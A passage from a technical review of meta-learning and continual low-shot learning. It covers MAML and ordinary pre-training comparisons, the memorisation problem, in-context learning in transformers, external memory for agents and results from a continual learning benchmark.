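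Supporters also argue that a model can learn to resist forgetting, and the evidence for this is good. OML and ANML beat ordinary pre-training on the same characters by more than 40 points. Wu and colleagues report that MAML forgets badly on a sequence of few-shot tasks, and that adding a standard penalty on weight changes does not solve the problem. Their own solution, however, relies on storage. It starts every task from the same weights and stores a description of each class, using about 12 kilobytes per task. This preserves the old classes, but learning earlier tasks does not make later ones easier.

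The objection is that rehearsal moves the need for prior data to an earlier stage. By Le and colleagues' definition, none of these models is a continual low-shot learner. ANML used 19,260 images of 963 characters before it learned 600 new ones, and the photograph benchmark supplies 140,000 training images for test sequences of at most 50. A stream could not easily provide such practice either, because the remember set draws on all 963 characters after every new one, and a strict stream rules out that access to old data.

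This objection matters little in practice for a company with a large archive, but it does matter where earlier data are hard to obtain, as with the welding data. Narayanan and colleagues had the same difficulty, because their method needs source data with the same kind of input as the stream and concepts that apply to both. Letters and digits meet this condition and have no classes in common. For chest X-rays, they lacked the data for a fully separate source, so they meta-trained the model on different images from two of the four hospitals, with tuberculosis among the diagnoses. Only the last two hospitals were new to the model, and its accuracy at the end was lowest on one of them, Shenzhen.

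There is less evidence about streams that differ in kind from those used in meta-training than about longer streams. Beaulieu and colleagues leave new types of task to future work. The photograph benchmark meta-trains on living things and tests on objects, but it has no comparison without that shift, so its low scores may only reflect how hard the images are. Moving from letters to digits does change the classes, though the researchers chose the concepts to apply to both. Caccia and colleagues' font tasks were a more demanding test, and fixed features failed on them.

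Javed and White see an important next step in learning the features online, without a separate meta-training phase. They suggest keeping a buffer of recent data, periodically optimising the features on it, and holding them fixed in between. Their initial experiments were encouraging, but they give no figures. With 25 images per task, the buffer would need to cover many tasks to provide useful sequences for rehearsal.

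## Experiments that vary the prior data

A meta-training set may help for two reasons. It gives a network practice at adapting to small tasks, and it contains thousands of images from which any network could learn good features. The difference matters when data arrives as a stream, because a learner could get features from any large dataset of similar images, but practice at adapting requires many separate tasks. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by training without the practice, changing the tasks or removing the labels.

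### Which layers MAML changes

MAML's inner loop can change every layer of a network. The last layer has to change in every task because its outputs stand for different classes each time. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the earlier layers, which compute the features, have to change too.

"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" (Raghu et al., 2020) trained a network on miniImageNet with standard MAML, then froze its four convolutional layers during testing so that only the last layer could adapt. Accuracy on 5-way tasks fell only from 63.1% to 61.0% with five examples per class, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. Even without freezing, the inner loop barely changed the convolutional layers' outputs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their outputs before and after adaptation scored above 0.9, while the last layer's scored below 0.5.

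ANIL ("almost no inner loop") restricts adaptation to the last layer during meta-training as well, and its accuracy was 61.5%. When Raghu and colleagues also discarded the last layer after training and classified each new image by its cosine similarity to the support images, accuracy was 62.2%. On this benchmark, a MAML network therefore works much like a prototypical network.

That result depends on new tasks needing the same features as old ones. BOIL, a variant of MAML, does the reverse of ANIL by freezing the last layer in the inner loop, which forces the earlier layers to change (*FORML*, 2024). *Meta-ticket* (2022) notes that BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different dataset, and suggests that reusing features may be a poor strategy there. ANIL's low score on the font tasks in OSAKA fits this.

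### Ordinary training instead of practice

Few-shot accuracy may depend mostly on a network's features, so Raghu and colleagues tested whether a network could learn them equally well without episodes. They trained the same network to classify all the training classes at once, and again compared test images by cosine similarity. It scored 54.4%, compared with 62.2% after ANIL training and 43.2% with random weights, so training the network to adapt seemed to produce better features.

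Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. Their "Baseline" also learns to classify all the training classes, but it trains a new linear last layer on the support set for each new task. "Baseline++" uses a last layer that compares directions in feature space, which pulls images of the same class closer together. The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy in per cent. CUB is the dataset of bird species, and the last column is for networks trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds.

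| Method | miniImageNet, 4 layers | miniImageNet, 18 layers | CUB, 18 layers | miniImageNet to CUB, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 | 65.6 |
| Baseline++ | 66.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | 62.0 |
| Matching network | 63.5 | 68.9 | 84.5 | 53.1 |
| Prototypical network | 64.2 | 73.7 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| MAML | 62.7 | 65.7 | 83.5 | 51.3 |
| Relation network | 66.6 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 57.7 |

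With an 18-layer network, ordinary training (Baseline) beat every meta-learning method on miniImageNet. Its lead over MAML grew from 8.6 percentage points to 14.3 when the test classes were birds. Chen and colleagues attribute the wider gap to MAML's lack of adaptation. MAML takes only a few gradient steps on a new task, while Baseline trains its new layer for 100. Increasing MAML's steps to 100 improved its accuracy considerably.

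Meta-learning did better than Baseline when the training and test classes were all birds, especially with one example per class, where the 18-layer prototypical network scored 73.0% and Baseline 65.5%. It also did better on one-shot handwritten characters, where MAML scored 98.6% and Baseline 94.9%. Chen and colleagues suspect that Baseline overfitted the characters because they trained it without data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images.

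Such details probably explain much of the disagreement with Raghu and colleagues. Without augmentation, the four-layer Baseline's accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 62.5% to 54.5%. Replacing its new linear layer with a nearest-neighbour rule, which resembles the cosine comparison, lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%. Each drop is about as large as the whole advantage of ANIL training. Changing only the optimiser and its settings raised the one-shot accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 53.6% to 59.2% in *Meta-Baseline* (2020).

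Ordinary training, done carefully, set a new record in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They trained a 12-layer network on the 64 miniImageNet classes, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression to each support set. This scored 79.6% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 78.6% for the best meta-learning method using a network of the same size. Self-distillation, in which a fresh copy of the network learns from both the labels and the first network's predictions, raised the score to 82.1%.

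Such comparisons may favour ordinary training because its labels contain more information. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) points out that the two approaches require different amounts of annotation work. An annotator who picks one of 64 classes supplies up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits, while one who picks from five supplies at most 2.3 bits. When the labels contain equal information, the paper proves a tighter upper bound on error for meta-learning than for ordinary training. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but the argument matters for streams, where each label may only distinguish one class from four others.

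### A matched comparison

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, compared MAML with ordinary training using the same networks and optimiser, and trained every model until it stopped improving. They measured each difference as an effect size,

d = (mean accuracy after ordinary training − mean accuracy of MAML) / spread of accuracy across test tasks,

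and counted a winner only if the difference exceeded one percentage point, which was usually about 0.06 on this scale.

They also measured how diverse each dataset's tasks are. For each task, they fit the last layer of a fixed network and computed the Fisher information of every weight in the network, which shows which weights matter for that task. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the resulting vectors for pairs of tasks. It is 0.119 for miniImageNet and 0.173 for Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets.

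On datasets with task diversity below 0.146, ordinary training won 20 comparisons, MAML won 19, and one was too close to call. Above that value, MAML won 18, ordinary training won 6, and 18 were too close to call. Miranda and colleagues conclude that, on average, MAML does better when tasks are diverse and ordinary training does better when they are not. They acknowledge that both average effect sizes are small, at about 0.1, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. With the usual spread in accuracy, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of less than two percentage points.

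The evidence that diversity is the cause is weaker still. Sixteen of the 42 high-diversity comparisons use one dataset with networks of different widths. Within the low-diversity group, the pattern is reversed: the three least diverse datasets, two made from CIFAR-100 and one of aircraft, all favoured MAML, with effects of up to 1.0. The datasets of textures, abstract art and flowers were more diverse and favoured ordinary training, with effects between 0.4 and 1.3. These large differences between datasets aren't visible in the small averages, and the diversity coefficient doesn't predict them.

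Later work only partly supports the role of diversity. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) compared twelve image datasets and found that accuracy rises more strongly with diversity for MAML than for ordinary training. But *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found that similarity to the test tasks matters more than diversity. It sampled training tasks either equally often or with equal weight on each branch of a similarity tree, so that near-duplicates came up less. The second method's more diverse sample helped only when it also brought the training tasks closer to the test tasks.

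*Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) suggests why more diversity can hurt. Its tasks are linear rules that share some features, and it defines diversity as the part of their variation that lies outside those features. Too much of this variation hides what the tasks have in common. Tasks also need to vary in how they use the shared features, because the data contain no information about a feature that no training task uses.

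### The memorisation problem

Tasks can also be alike in a way that makes adaptation unnecessary. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that must estimate how far an object has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the support set shows it at known angles. The model needs these examples for an unfamiliar object because nothing else reveals the object's standard position. But if it meta-trains on only 50 objects, it can memorise the standard position of each, recognise the object in the query image and ignore the support set. It then reaches a low training loss without learning to adapt.

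Shuffling labels prevents a model from ignoring the support set in ordinary few-shot classification. An image of a dog may have label 1 in one episode and label 4 in another, and the correct label can be determined only from the support set. A 5-way model that ignores the support set can do no better than 20% accuracy, however well it has learned the 64 training classes, so it has to use the examples to reduce the loss. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) does the same for models that translate commands into symbols, by swapping the output symbols throughout a dataset.

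Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling by giving each training class one permanent label. In 5-way tasks, each label therefore covered about 13 of the 64 miniImageNet classes. The table shows MAML's accuracy in per cent, with and without their proposed remedy.

| Tasks with permanent labels | Method | Training tasks, before adapting | New tasks, after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.2 | 7.8 |
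| | MAML with penalty | 5.0 | 83.3 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.4 | 26.3 |
| | MAML with penalty | 20.0 | 43.6 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | MAML | 21.0 | 41.6 |
| | MAML with penalty | 20.2 | 53.8 |

In the one-shot tasks, MAML classified training images almost perfectly before it was given any support examples, but its accuracy on new classes was close to chance. The 5-shot result on miniImageNet is less clear. MAML's accuracy before adapting was near chance, so it had not memorised the classes, but it still did much worse than the 63% it usually reaches with shuffled labels.

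The remedy limits how much the network can store about particular training tasks. It adds noise to the weights that stay fixed in the inner loop and penalises the KL divergence between their distribution and a standard normal. Memorising 50 standard positions requires precise weights, so it incurs a large penalty, whereas reading them from the support set does not. On the rotation problem, this reduced mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML, and from 8.48 to 2.89 for a conditional neural process, a model that summarises the support set with a network. The angles ran from 0 to 10, so if they were spread evenly, always answering 5 would have given an error of 8.3. On miniImageNet, however, the penalised model only just beat a nearest-neighbour rule, which scored 51.0% on 5-shot tasks.

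Labels in a natural stream usually stay fixed. A cup is still a cup in the next room, and a drug that suits a symptom can't be swapped for a random one. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) notes that designing tasks which no single function can solve takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. FOML, the online method that works without task boundaries, requires one function to fit all tasks, which is the condition that allows memorisation.

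Memorising is also partly correct for a continual learner, because if a class returns with the same label, the learner should remember it without new examples. But if the learner can classify familiar classes from memory, it isn't trained to use a support set, which hurts it when unfamiliar classes arrive. In a classification stream, the learner could make the support set necessary by shuffling the labels itself. However, a learner that may keep no old examples can shuffle only the current task's labels. Five labels have 120 possible orders, but the five classes stay the same, so the learner would practise matching labels to classes it has already learned.

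### Tasks from unlabelled data

Building a meta-training set normally requires labels, because an episode needs several images of each class. Hsu, Levine and Finn (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning*, construct episodes without them. Their method, CACTUs, works as follows:

1. Train a network on unlabelled images with an existing unsupervised method, and use it to turn each image into a list of features.
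2. Sort the images into 500 clusters with similar features. Repeat this up to 100 times, stretching the features at random each time to get different clusters.
3. Pick one of these groupings, treat a few of its clusters as classes, and give them labels in random order.
4. Use these episodes to meta-train a new network on the original images, with MAML or as a prototypical network.

The table compares the MAML version with three alternatives. Figures are accuracy in per cent on tasks with real classes.

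| Method | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 50-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on each task | 27.6 | 38.5 | 59.6 | 24.9 |
| Linear classifier on the unsupervised features | 29.4 | 39.8 | 65.3 | 43.2 |
| CACTUs with MAML | 39.9 | 54.0 | 69.6 | 48.1 |
| MAML with real labels | 46.8 | 62.1 | 75.5 | 84.6 |

Training from scratch gives a fairer estimate of what a model can learn from 25 images than the 26.6% from matching pixels. With training from scratch as the baseline, CACTUs achieves about two-thirds of the benefit of labelled meta-training on 5-shot photographs, but only 39% on 20-way characters. It also does much better than a linear classifier trained on the features used to form its clusters, so meta-training added something those features lacked.

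Meta-training tasks need some structure. When Hsu and colleagues assigned Omniglot images to clusters at random, MAML scored 25.7% on 5-way 5-shot tasks, far below the 74.8% of a network trained from scratch. A random support set gives no information about its query set, so the network learned nothing useful about adapting. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) predicts that the accuracy of CACTUs, which builds its tasks from clusters, will rise as clustering methods improve.

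A later method, UMTRA, avoids clustering by drawing a few images at random and treating each as its own class. It alters these images to make the query images. *Few-Shot Unsupervised Continual Learning through Meta-Examples* (2020) reports that UMTRA's results are comparable to CACTUs'. The method relies on a large pool of classes. Five random images from the miniImageNet training set belong to five different classes 85% of the time, but five random images from a single 5-way 5-shot task do so only 6% of the time. In a stream without stored examples, most of UMTRA's practice tasks would therefore train the network to separate images of the same class.

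*Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* (2026) replaces clustering with existing models. Several pre-trained models each label the same unlabelled images with probabilities, and each model's labels make one practice task. The method gives a task more weight if the model is confident and spreads the images evenly across its classes. It needs no new labels, but it does need models that have already been trained. CACTUs also avoids labelling its prior data, but it still needs a body of images before the first task, and it assumes that later tasks will have the same kind of input. Its miniImageNet experiments use all 38,400 training images.

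### What any large dataset can supply

In image classification, the meta-training set contributes mostly features, and a network can learn these without episodes or labels. Tian and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on the miniImageNet training images with two self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone. With five examples per class, these networks scored 73.0% and 73.9%, compared with 73.8% for a network trained with labels. With one example per class, the network trained with labels scored 1.5 to 3.4 points higher.

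The images used for prior training need not come from the same dataset as the tasks. After ordinary training on 712 ImageNet classes, a network averaged 68.0% on the ten parts of Meta-Dataset, which include traffic signs, fungi and sketches. The best earlier results for each part averaged 60.9%. FLUID's comparison also favoured ordinary training on ImageNet. The bird experiments with MetaCL started from a network trained on ImageNet, so they had this advantage without any meta-training. However, *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) argues that few-shot scores are too optimistic when a model has first trained on plentiful labelled data similar to the test tasks. It proposes using separate datasets with no classes in common to measure how accuracy depends on their similarity.

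A low-shot stream is a poor source of such features, and not only because it is small. Tian and colleagues also trained a network with shared features but separate output layers, so that it never had to choose among all 64 classes at once. One-shot accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.5%, even though all the data were available throughout. They attribute their method's success partly to merging many small tasks into one large one, which a learner can't do if it has to discard each task before the next arrives.

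Practice on many distinct tasks matters most where good features are not enough to determine the answer. In the rotation problem, a network could recognise every part of a new object and still not know its standard position. Training on the 50 objects together and then fine-tuning on the new one left an error of 7.33, more than three times the 2.26 of penalised MAML with the same objects. MAML's sine-curve experiment showed a similar gap. A larger collection of photographs would not obviously help, because the network has not learned how to use the support set. To learn this from a stream, it would need to practise on examples from many earlier objects, with some protection against memorising them.

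## Evidence from large pre-trained models

Large language models can learn from a support set, although nobody built a labelled meta-training set for them. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. After long training on ordinary text, it can learn a task from a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 solved 34% of three-digit additions with only an instruction, 66% with one worked example and 80% with more examples.

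### Pre-training as the outer loop

Brown and colleagues describe pre-training as the outer loop of a meta-learner and in-context learning as its inner loop. Web pages include lists of sums, of misspelt words with their corrections, and of English words with French translations. To predict the later lines of such a list, a model has to work out the pattern from the earlier ones. Pre-training minimises

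−Σₜ log p(xₜ given x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is token t of a passage. Every term scores a prediction that the model makes after reading the preceding tokens, so the early lines of a list act as a support set and the later lines as a query set. On this reading, the training text is an unplanned collection of tasks, mixed with a great deal of text that has no such structure.

*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing list-like passages from the training data damages in-context learning more than removing other text. The researchers looked for pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text where training on one phrase made the other easier to predict. Removing these pairs lowered in-context accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for removing text at random. The drop persisted when they excluded simple word-for-word repetition.

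Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its input or recognises tasks from its training data. This is hard to check when the training text runs to hundreds of billions of words, so later researchers trained small models on tasks they designed themselves.

### Which data make a model use its context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each training sequence showed eight labelled images, and the model had to label a ninth. Every character always had the same label, so the model could do the task entirely from memory. MAML memorised its training classes under this condition in the experiments by Yin and colleagues.

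Two tests separated memory from in-context learning. In the first, the eight examples showed two unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, so only the context could give the answer. In the second, none of the eight examples showed the character to be labeled, so the model had to rely on memory.

When Chan and colleagues drew the characters in each sequence independently, the model memorised labels and failed the in-context test. It passed when the sequences were "bursty", with the ninth character appearing three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not pass by copying the most frequent label. Natural text is also bursty, because an unusual name that occurs once in an article tends to occur again. Using more characters, more variation between drawings of the same character, or labels with several meanings also strengthened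 in-context learning, but generally weakened the model's memory of labels from training.

The model did well at both when the frequency of characters followed Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item appears with frequency proportional to 1/n, roughly as words do. It could then memorise the common characters and use the context for rare ones, a combination that a continual learner also needs. The data alone were not sufficient, because recurrent networks of similar size did not learn in context from the same sequences.

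In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such models for much longer. The ability emerged and then faded because the models gradually came to rely on memorised labels, even as the training loss kept falling. Penalising large weights helped preserve it. A model that trains indefinitely on a stream of recurring classes might therefore lose some of its ability to learn new ones.

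### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how the number of training tasks affects in-context learning. Each task was a linear rule with eight weights drawn from a normal distribution. A transformer read up to 16 noisy examples of a rule and predicted the next output. They trained it on a fixed set of M rules and tested it on new rules drawn from the same distribution.

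Two ideal learners provided a comparison. A memorising learner assumes that the current rule is one of the M training rules. After some examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) it predicts with the average

ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢwᵢ, where πᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. A general learner assumes only the normal distribution. It uses ridge regression, which picks the w that minimises

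Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²‖w‖².

The memorising learner and the general learner can give very different estimates. Suppose the rules have a single weight, the training rules were +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. A new rule has the weight 0.3, and the learner is given one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.3. The memorising learner estimates 0.83 and the general learner 0.24. After ten such examples, the general learner estimates 0.29, while the memorising learner estimates 1.00, because the added data increase the probability it assigns to the wrong rule, +1.

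When trained on few rules, the transformer behaved like the memorising learner and did badly on new rules. Between 16,384 and 32,768 training rules, its behaviour changed to match ridge regression, and it solved new rules nearly as well as possible. Memorising would still have given a slightly lower training loss at that point, so the model generalised partly because training did not fully minimise the loss.

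The model also trained on 128 million sequences (500,000 batches of 256), so each of the 32,768 rules came up about 3,900 times, with fresh examples each time. A stream that presents each task once would need millions of tasks to provide comparable training.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found a similar change with images in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made each task from the MNIST digits by applying a different random linear transformation to the pixels and a different shuffle to the labels. A transformer trained on few tasks memorised them. Trained on more, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, which does not help with a new task. Trained on still more, on the order of ten thousand, it learned unseen tasks from their examples, including tasks made from other image datasets. Small models did not show this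 change. Across architectures, how well a model learned depended more on how much information it could carry from earlier examples to its next prediction than on its number of weights.

Two papers from 2025 help explain these thresholds. *Asymptotic Theory of In-Context Learning by Linear Attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer and derives a sharp transition from memorising to general learning, with the required number of tasks growing in proportion to the number of input dimensions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts the outputs of transformers throughout training from a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. The description needed to memorise M tasks gets longer as M grows, while the description of the general rule stays the same length. The coding theorem in the theory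 section involves the same trade-off.

The second paper also explains why in-context learning fades. If memorising the training tasks lowers the loss slightly on every sequence, then over a long enough training run the total reduction outweighs the added complexity. With more tasks, memorising adds more complexity and lowers the loss by less, because a large set of tasks resembles the whole distribution. The time until memorising takes over should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the researchers found.

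### Recognition and learning in language models

Language models sometimes use the examples in a prompt to recognise a task they already know how to solve, and sometimes learn something new from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The models evidently already knew how to solve the tasks and used the examples to recognise the kind of task, its topic and its format. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. Small models kept giving the usual labels. The largest models gave the reversed labels often enough to score below chance by the usual ones, so they must have learned from the examples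 something that contradicted their pre-training.

People outside the developer cannot tell how new a task is to a commercial model. Korte and colleagues point out that an undisclosed training corpus shapes the model's initial state in ways researchers cannot inspect. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise measures it is hard to tell whether the abilities of large models amount to genuine meta-learning. The controlled experiments show that next-token training can produce a general learner, given enough varied tasks. How often a large model relies on that ability rather than on recognition depends on the task.

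### What an endless stream still requires

A pre-trained language model doesn't meet Le and colleagues' definition of a continual low-shot learner, because it has prior knowledge from an enormous body of text. For many applications this is acceptable, because pre-training supplies prior knowledge that a stream of small tasks cannot. But three difficulties with the stream itself remain.

The first is space. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for two tasks with 25 examples of 40 tokens each. A million-token window holds a thousand such tasks, but an endless stream would fill that too. Models also don't always use long windows well. In a board-game test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when it had to condense its history at 250,000 tokens than when it could let it grow to about 880,000. Claude Fable 5, however, scored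 11.9 points lower with the 250,000-token limit.

A second difficulty is that the model's weights are fixed, so it retains what it learns from the stream only as long as that information stays in its input. By the thousandth task, the model may have more useful examples in its input, but it is no better at learning from examples than it was at the first task. In the terms of the earlier sections, the inner loop runs during the stream but the outer loop has stopped.

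Finally, examples help less on unusual tasks. Even with examples, GPT-3 stayed near chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Training data have since become far more varied, so more tasks are familiar to newer models, though some remain unfamiliar.

### External memory

The simplest response is to add an external memory without retraining the model. After each task, an agent (a language model that acts through tools) saves a transcript, a summary or a reusable procedure. Before the next task, it searches this memory and copies the most relevant entries into its input. Because the weights don't change, there is no catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense.

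Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that the conflict between stability and plasticity remains even if an agent can store unlimited notes, because its input is limited and old and new experiences compete for retrieval. This competition gets worse as the store grows. Suppose the search ranks a useful note above any given useless one 99% of the time, and the agent copies the top ten notes into its input. With 100 useless notes in the store, one on average ranks above the useful note, so the useful note is usually copied. With 10,000, about 100 rank above it, and the agent effectively forgets the useful note even though it is still stored. Hu and colleagues separate two design choices, how an agent represents an experience and how it organises experiences for retrieval, and test them on sequences of tasks in simulated environments.

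Retrieving skills too widely can also hurt performance. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests agents on a 12-round stream of code repairs in which families of similar bugs recur. It holds the stored skills fixed and varies only which tasks can retrieve them. This alone determined whether a skill that helped with its own family improved or harmed overall performance. Restricting each skill to its family helped, but that requires knowing which family each task belongs to, which is the familiar problem of task labels.

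### Updating the weights

Fine-tuning the model on data it has seen in the stream frees up space in its input, but brings back catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) limits the forgetting by changing very few weights. It uses a network with a large table of memory slots, and each token activates only a few of them. When new text arrives, the method trains only the slots that this text activates much more than ordinary text does. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. For the same level of new knowledge, the score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with a standard method that trains small added parts.

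*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) is about learning more from little text. For each new passage, the model writes its own training material, such as a list of implications, and fine-tunes on it. An outer loop uses reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of material that help the model answer questions about the passage correctly without seeing it. Accuracy on these questions rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages alone. The outer loop needs a set of passages with questions, so the method is meta-learning with a meta-training set. When the model learned many passages in sequence, it forgot earlier ones.

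### Parts that learn at different speeds

MAML has a fast inner loop and a slow outer loop. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to language models. While the model reads a long text, it keeps taking gradient steps on next-token prediction, which store what it has read in some of its weights. Meta-learning during the original training prepares the starting weights for these steps. For models with three billion weights, the loss improved with longer texts just as it did for a standard transformer that attends to all the earlier text, and at 128,000 tokens the model ran 2.7 times as fast as that transformer.

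*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), from Google, extends the idea to a whole range of speeds. It treats a network as a set of learning problems inside one another, each with its own update rate. Its "continuum memory system" is a chain of blocks in which block ℓ changes only once every Cℓ steps, using the updates accumulated since the last change:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − (sum of the last Cℓ updates), if the step number is a multiple of Cℓ.

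θ_ℓ does not change between these steps. A block with a small Cℓ adapts to the current passage, while one with a large Cℓ updates too rarely for a single passage to overwrite much of it. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes, an input that changes with every token and weights that never change after training.

The demonstration model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion weights. Google reported that it beat transformers and recent recurrent networks of similar size at language modelling, common-sense questions and finding facts in long texts. These tests show that the architecture works, but a model can do well on them without getting better from one small task to the next. The best speed for the slowest block also depends on how the stream changes, as the best window did in Lanzillota and colleagues' analysis.

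### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests whether agents improve along a sequence of related problems in each of six domains. In one domain, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure table names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused, so it scores higher if it remembers the conventions and needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes false. The other domains are fixing software, monitoring radio signals, estimating patient survival, forecasting furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness.

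The benchmark runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every problem. If r and r₀ are the average rewards with and without experience and r_max is the highest possible, the normalised gain is

(r − r₀) / (r_max − r₀).

For example, a system that improves from 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1 has a gain of 10%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.44 has a gain of 30%, even though the first system still scores higher on every problem. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which replaces r₀ with GPT-5.4's score without experience so that all systems are compared with the same baseline.

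The benchmark covers OpenAI's Codex and five other kinds of system. The simplest keeps the whole history in the model's input. "Notepad" lets the model maintain its own notes, Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after every problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that condense their history when it gets long. The table gives percentage results from the June 2026 paper and from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which still listed only these twelve systems in late November 2026.

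| System | Model | Reward, paper | Gain, paper | Reward, leaderboard | Gain, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 |
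| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 15.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | −7.6 | 3.6 |

All the systems improved with experience, but none achieved much more than a quarter of the improvement available to it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepad with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, and for ACE, the most expensive system at about $63 per run. Mem0 is an exception, since its gain equals that of the full history in the paper and exceeds it on the leaderboard. Its reward is lower because it starts from a lower level. Most of these differences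 are small compared with the uncertainty, which is ±9 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

Claude Sonnet with a notepad shows why both scores are necessary. In the paper, it gained a respectable 18.2% from experience, but still scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 did with no experience. Among Google's models, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a generally more capable model does not necessarily learn more from a stream.

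The averages combine very different results across domains. The top system improved clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in patient survival, software and poker. In the survival studies, Asawa and colleagues found that spurious correlations misled every system. On the database, models often stuck to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them.

A high gain shows that a system learned the current database. Online meta-learning also aims to make learning the next database faster. The benchmark comes closest to measuring this when it splits the gain into plasticity, which is the gain while conditions stay the same, and stability, which is the gain on the first problem after they change, when only older experience can help. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability. The notepad with Claude Sonnet had the most, though it adapted less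 well to new information. The sequences have between 12 and 120 problems, and the benchmark has not yet tested systems that update their weights.

### Streams built for reuse

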